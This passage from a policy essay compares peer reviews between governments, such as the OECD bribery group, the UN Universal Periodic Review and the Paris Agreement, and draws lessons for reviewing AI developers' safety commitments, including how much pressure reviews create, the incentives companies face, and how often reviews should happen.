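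There seems to be no overall figure for how often governments carry out the OECD's recommendations, and one would be hard to interpret. Suppose a country receives ten recommendations and carries out eight by publishing new guidance documents, but fails to hire prosecutors or protect whistleblowers. Its rate would be 80%, but it may have missed the only two that would help catch offenders. An AI review that published such a rate would need to list the most important recommendations separately.

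### Pressure that participants notice

Researchers have more often asked participants what they think of these reviews. Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues compared five reviews between governments in *Fears of the Peers?* (2019). They surveyed and interviewed participants about pressure from other governments and from the public.

Participants reported different amounts of pressure in different reviews. The better explanations were how the review worked as an institution and whether participants accepted that it should put pressure on them. The policy area, the host organisation and the reviewers' expertise did not explain the differences. The importance of acceptance is a warning for AI, because companies that filed Hiroshima reports objected strongly to any ranking. They might welcome a review that helped them learn but resist one that embarrassed them.

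In separate interviews and a survey, participants in human rights monitoring considered the UN's Universal Periodic Review particularly good at creating pressure. In that review, governments comment on each other's records, and the government under review must state publicly which recommendations it accepts. Participants thought the UN's expert committees were better at helping governments learn and at giving them an accurate picture of their own situation. An AI scheme might therefore need both rivals or officials to apply pressure and independent specialists to establish the facts.

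*The authority of peer reviews among states* compared three reviews of governments' efforts against corruption and found that they had different degrees of authority. One was the OECD's bribery group, the oldest and most developed review in its field. A summary from the British International Studies Association called the group a most-likely case for success, so if it struggles, many other reviews probably do too. Its successes are therefore limited evidence of how peer review would work for AI developers, who would be starting without decades of practice.

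Diplomats' reports of pressure do not show whether their governments complied. A diplomat may tell the survey that the pressure was intense even though their government changes nothing. Another government may carry out every recommendation because it had already planned the reforms, without its diplomat feeling any pressure. People who spend years working on a review may also want to believe that it matters, so their answers may overstate its influence.

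*Social pressure in the international human rights regime* (2023) studied reservations, which states enter when joining a treaty to exempt themselves from some of its obligations. Across nine human rights treaties, it found that states withdrew reservations in response to pressure from other states and from the committees that periodically review states. This is better evidence than a survey because it records what governments did, though a government can withdraw a reservation without treating anyone differently. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer deleting "where appropriate" from a promise, which would make the promise easier to enforce but would not add a safeguard.

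### What carries over to companies

States such as France and Germany expect to still be dealing with each other in 20 years, so a reputation for breaking promises can hurt either of them for a long time. Such a reputation may worry an AI company less, because the company could merge with a rival, run out of money, or believe that it will soon be too far ahead for its rivals' opinions to matter.

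Whether a company profits from keeping a promise can depend on how long it expects the review to matter. Suppose it would gain 3 units of profit by breaking the promise, then lose 1 unit through its worse reputation in each later year that the review still mattered to it. If there is a 90% chance each year that the review will go on mattering, the expected loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9, so keeping the promise is more profitable. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is only 1, and breaking the promise is more profitable. At 75%, the gain and the expected loss are equal. Reviews will probably have the least influence on a developer that expects to win the race outright, which is also the developer that others most need to restrain.

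*Achieving Universality* (Lane and Storey, 2026) examines states that withdrew from the Universal Periodic Review or refused to cooperate with it. Staying away would be even easier for a company. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.66 players who gave almost nothing in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one such player in total. When the others saw someone giving almost nothing, they cut their own contributions.

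Several AI developers have written this reaction into clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. One developer outside the scheme could therefore weaken the promises of those inside it. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that relying on review alone to change free riders' behavior would be unwise, and recommended adding other measures.

The experiment may underestimate the effect of review in some ways. Its players were anonymous students, known to their groups only by a letter, so a bad grade couldn't hurt their reputations outside the experiment. If a developer got a bad grade, its customers, employees and the newspapers could find out. Climate negotiators also expected criticism from non-government organisations to be more effective than criticism from other governments (KPBS 2023). If companies respond similarly, publishing a review's findings may influence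 them more than private complaints from rivals. But this was the negotiators' opinion, and nobody measured whether their governments cut emissions after such criticism.

The players also knew exactly what each of them had given. Countries' climate pledges are harder to compare because some cover total emissions and others cover emissions relative to economic output. Safety plans would be even harder to compare unless developers agreed on definitions first.

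In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland looked for features that influence how well reviews work in human rights, trade, labour and monetary policy. They found many of these in the Paris Agreement, including a combination of expert and peer review, repeated meetings, help for countries that lack capacity, and regular, open information. An AI scheme could copy all four. Repeated meetings would be the hardest to make effective, because they matter less to a company that is unsure it will survive until the next one.

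### How often to review

Reviews between governments are slow. Nuclear reports follow a three-year cycle, and the follow-up to the 2010 visit to the American regulator came more than three years later. International experts who visited the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas in August 2020 returned four years later. That pace may be acceptable for a reactor that will run for decades, but the leading AI model can change every few weeks.

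An annual review would be much faster, but its information would still often be out of date. Suppose each review describes a company as it was on 31 December and takes two months to finish, about as long as METR needed for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The information would be two months old when published and 14 months old just before the next review replaced it, for an average of eight months. With a review every quarter, the average age would be three and a half months.

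Quarterly reviews would need far more reviewers than annual ones. If a team needs two months to review each company, two teams could review nine developers once a year, but reviewing them every quarter would take six. People with the right skills are scarce, and each developer's security staff would have to spend much more time answering questions.

More frequent criticism may also achieve little. Del Ponte's participants evaluated one another after each of the last 15 rounds, and their production didn't fall. Del Ponte and colleagues described earlier experiments in which disapproval from other players increased contributions only temporarily. Developers could similarly come to treat a quarterly grade as routine paperwork.

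As Brundage and colleagues argued, periodic reviews suit things that change slowly, such as governance. A year between reviews also gives a developer time to finish a difficult security project, and a fixed date stops the developer from postponing an unwelcome review. For models and their safeguards, which change faster, the developer should update the relevant part of its plan whenever it starts a much larger training run, gives AI agents substantially more control over its research, or discovers that a safeguard has failed. The reviewers could then examine that part immediately and leave the rest for the annual review.

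The January plan should define these events precisely, for example as any training run that uses twice as much computing power as the company's previous largest. If the company decided only afterwards whether a run was large enough, it could put off a review when it had the most to lose from one. The definition should also refer to the start of training, not the model's release, because by release the reviewers could only comment on a safeguard that was already late.
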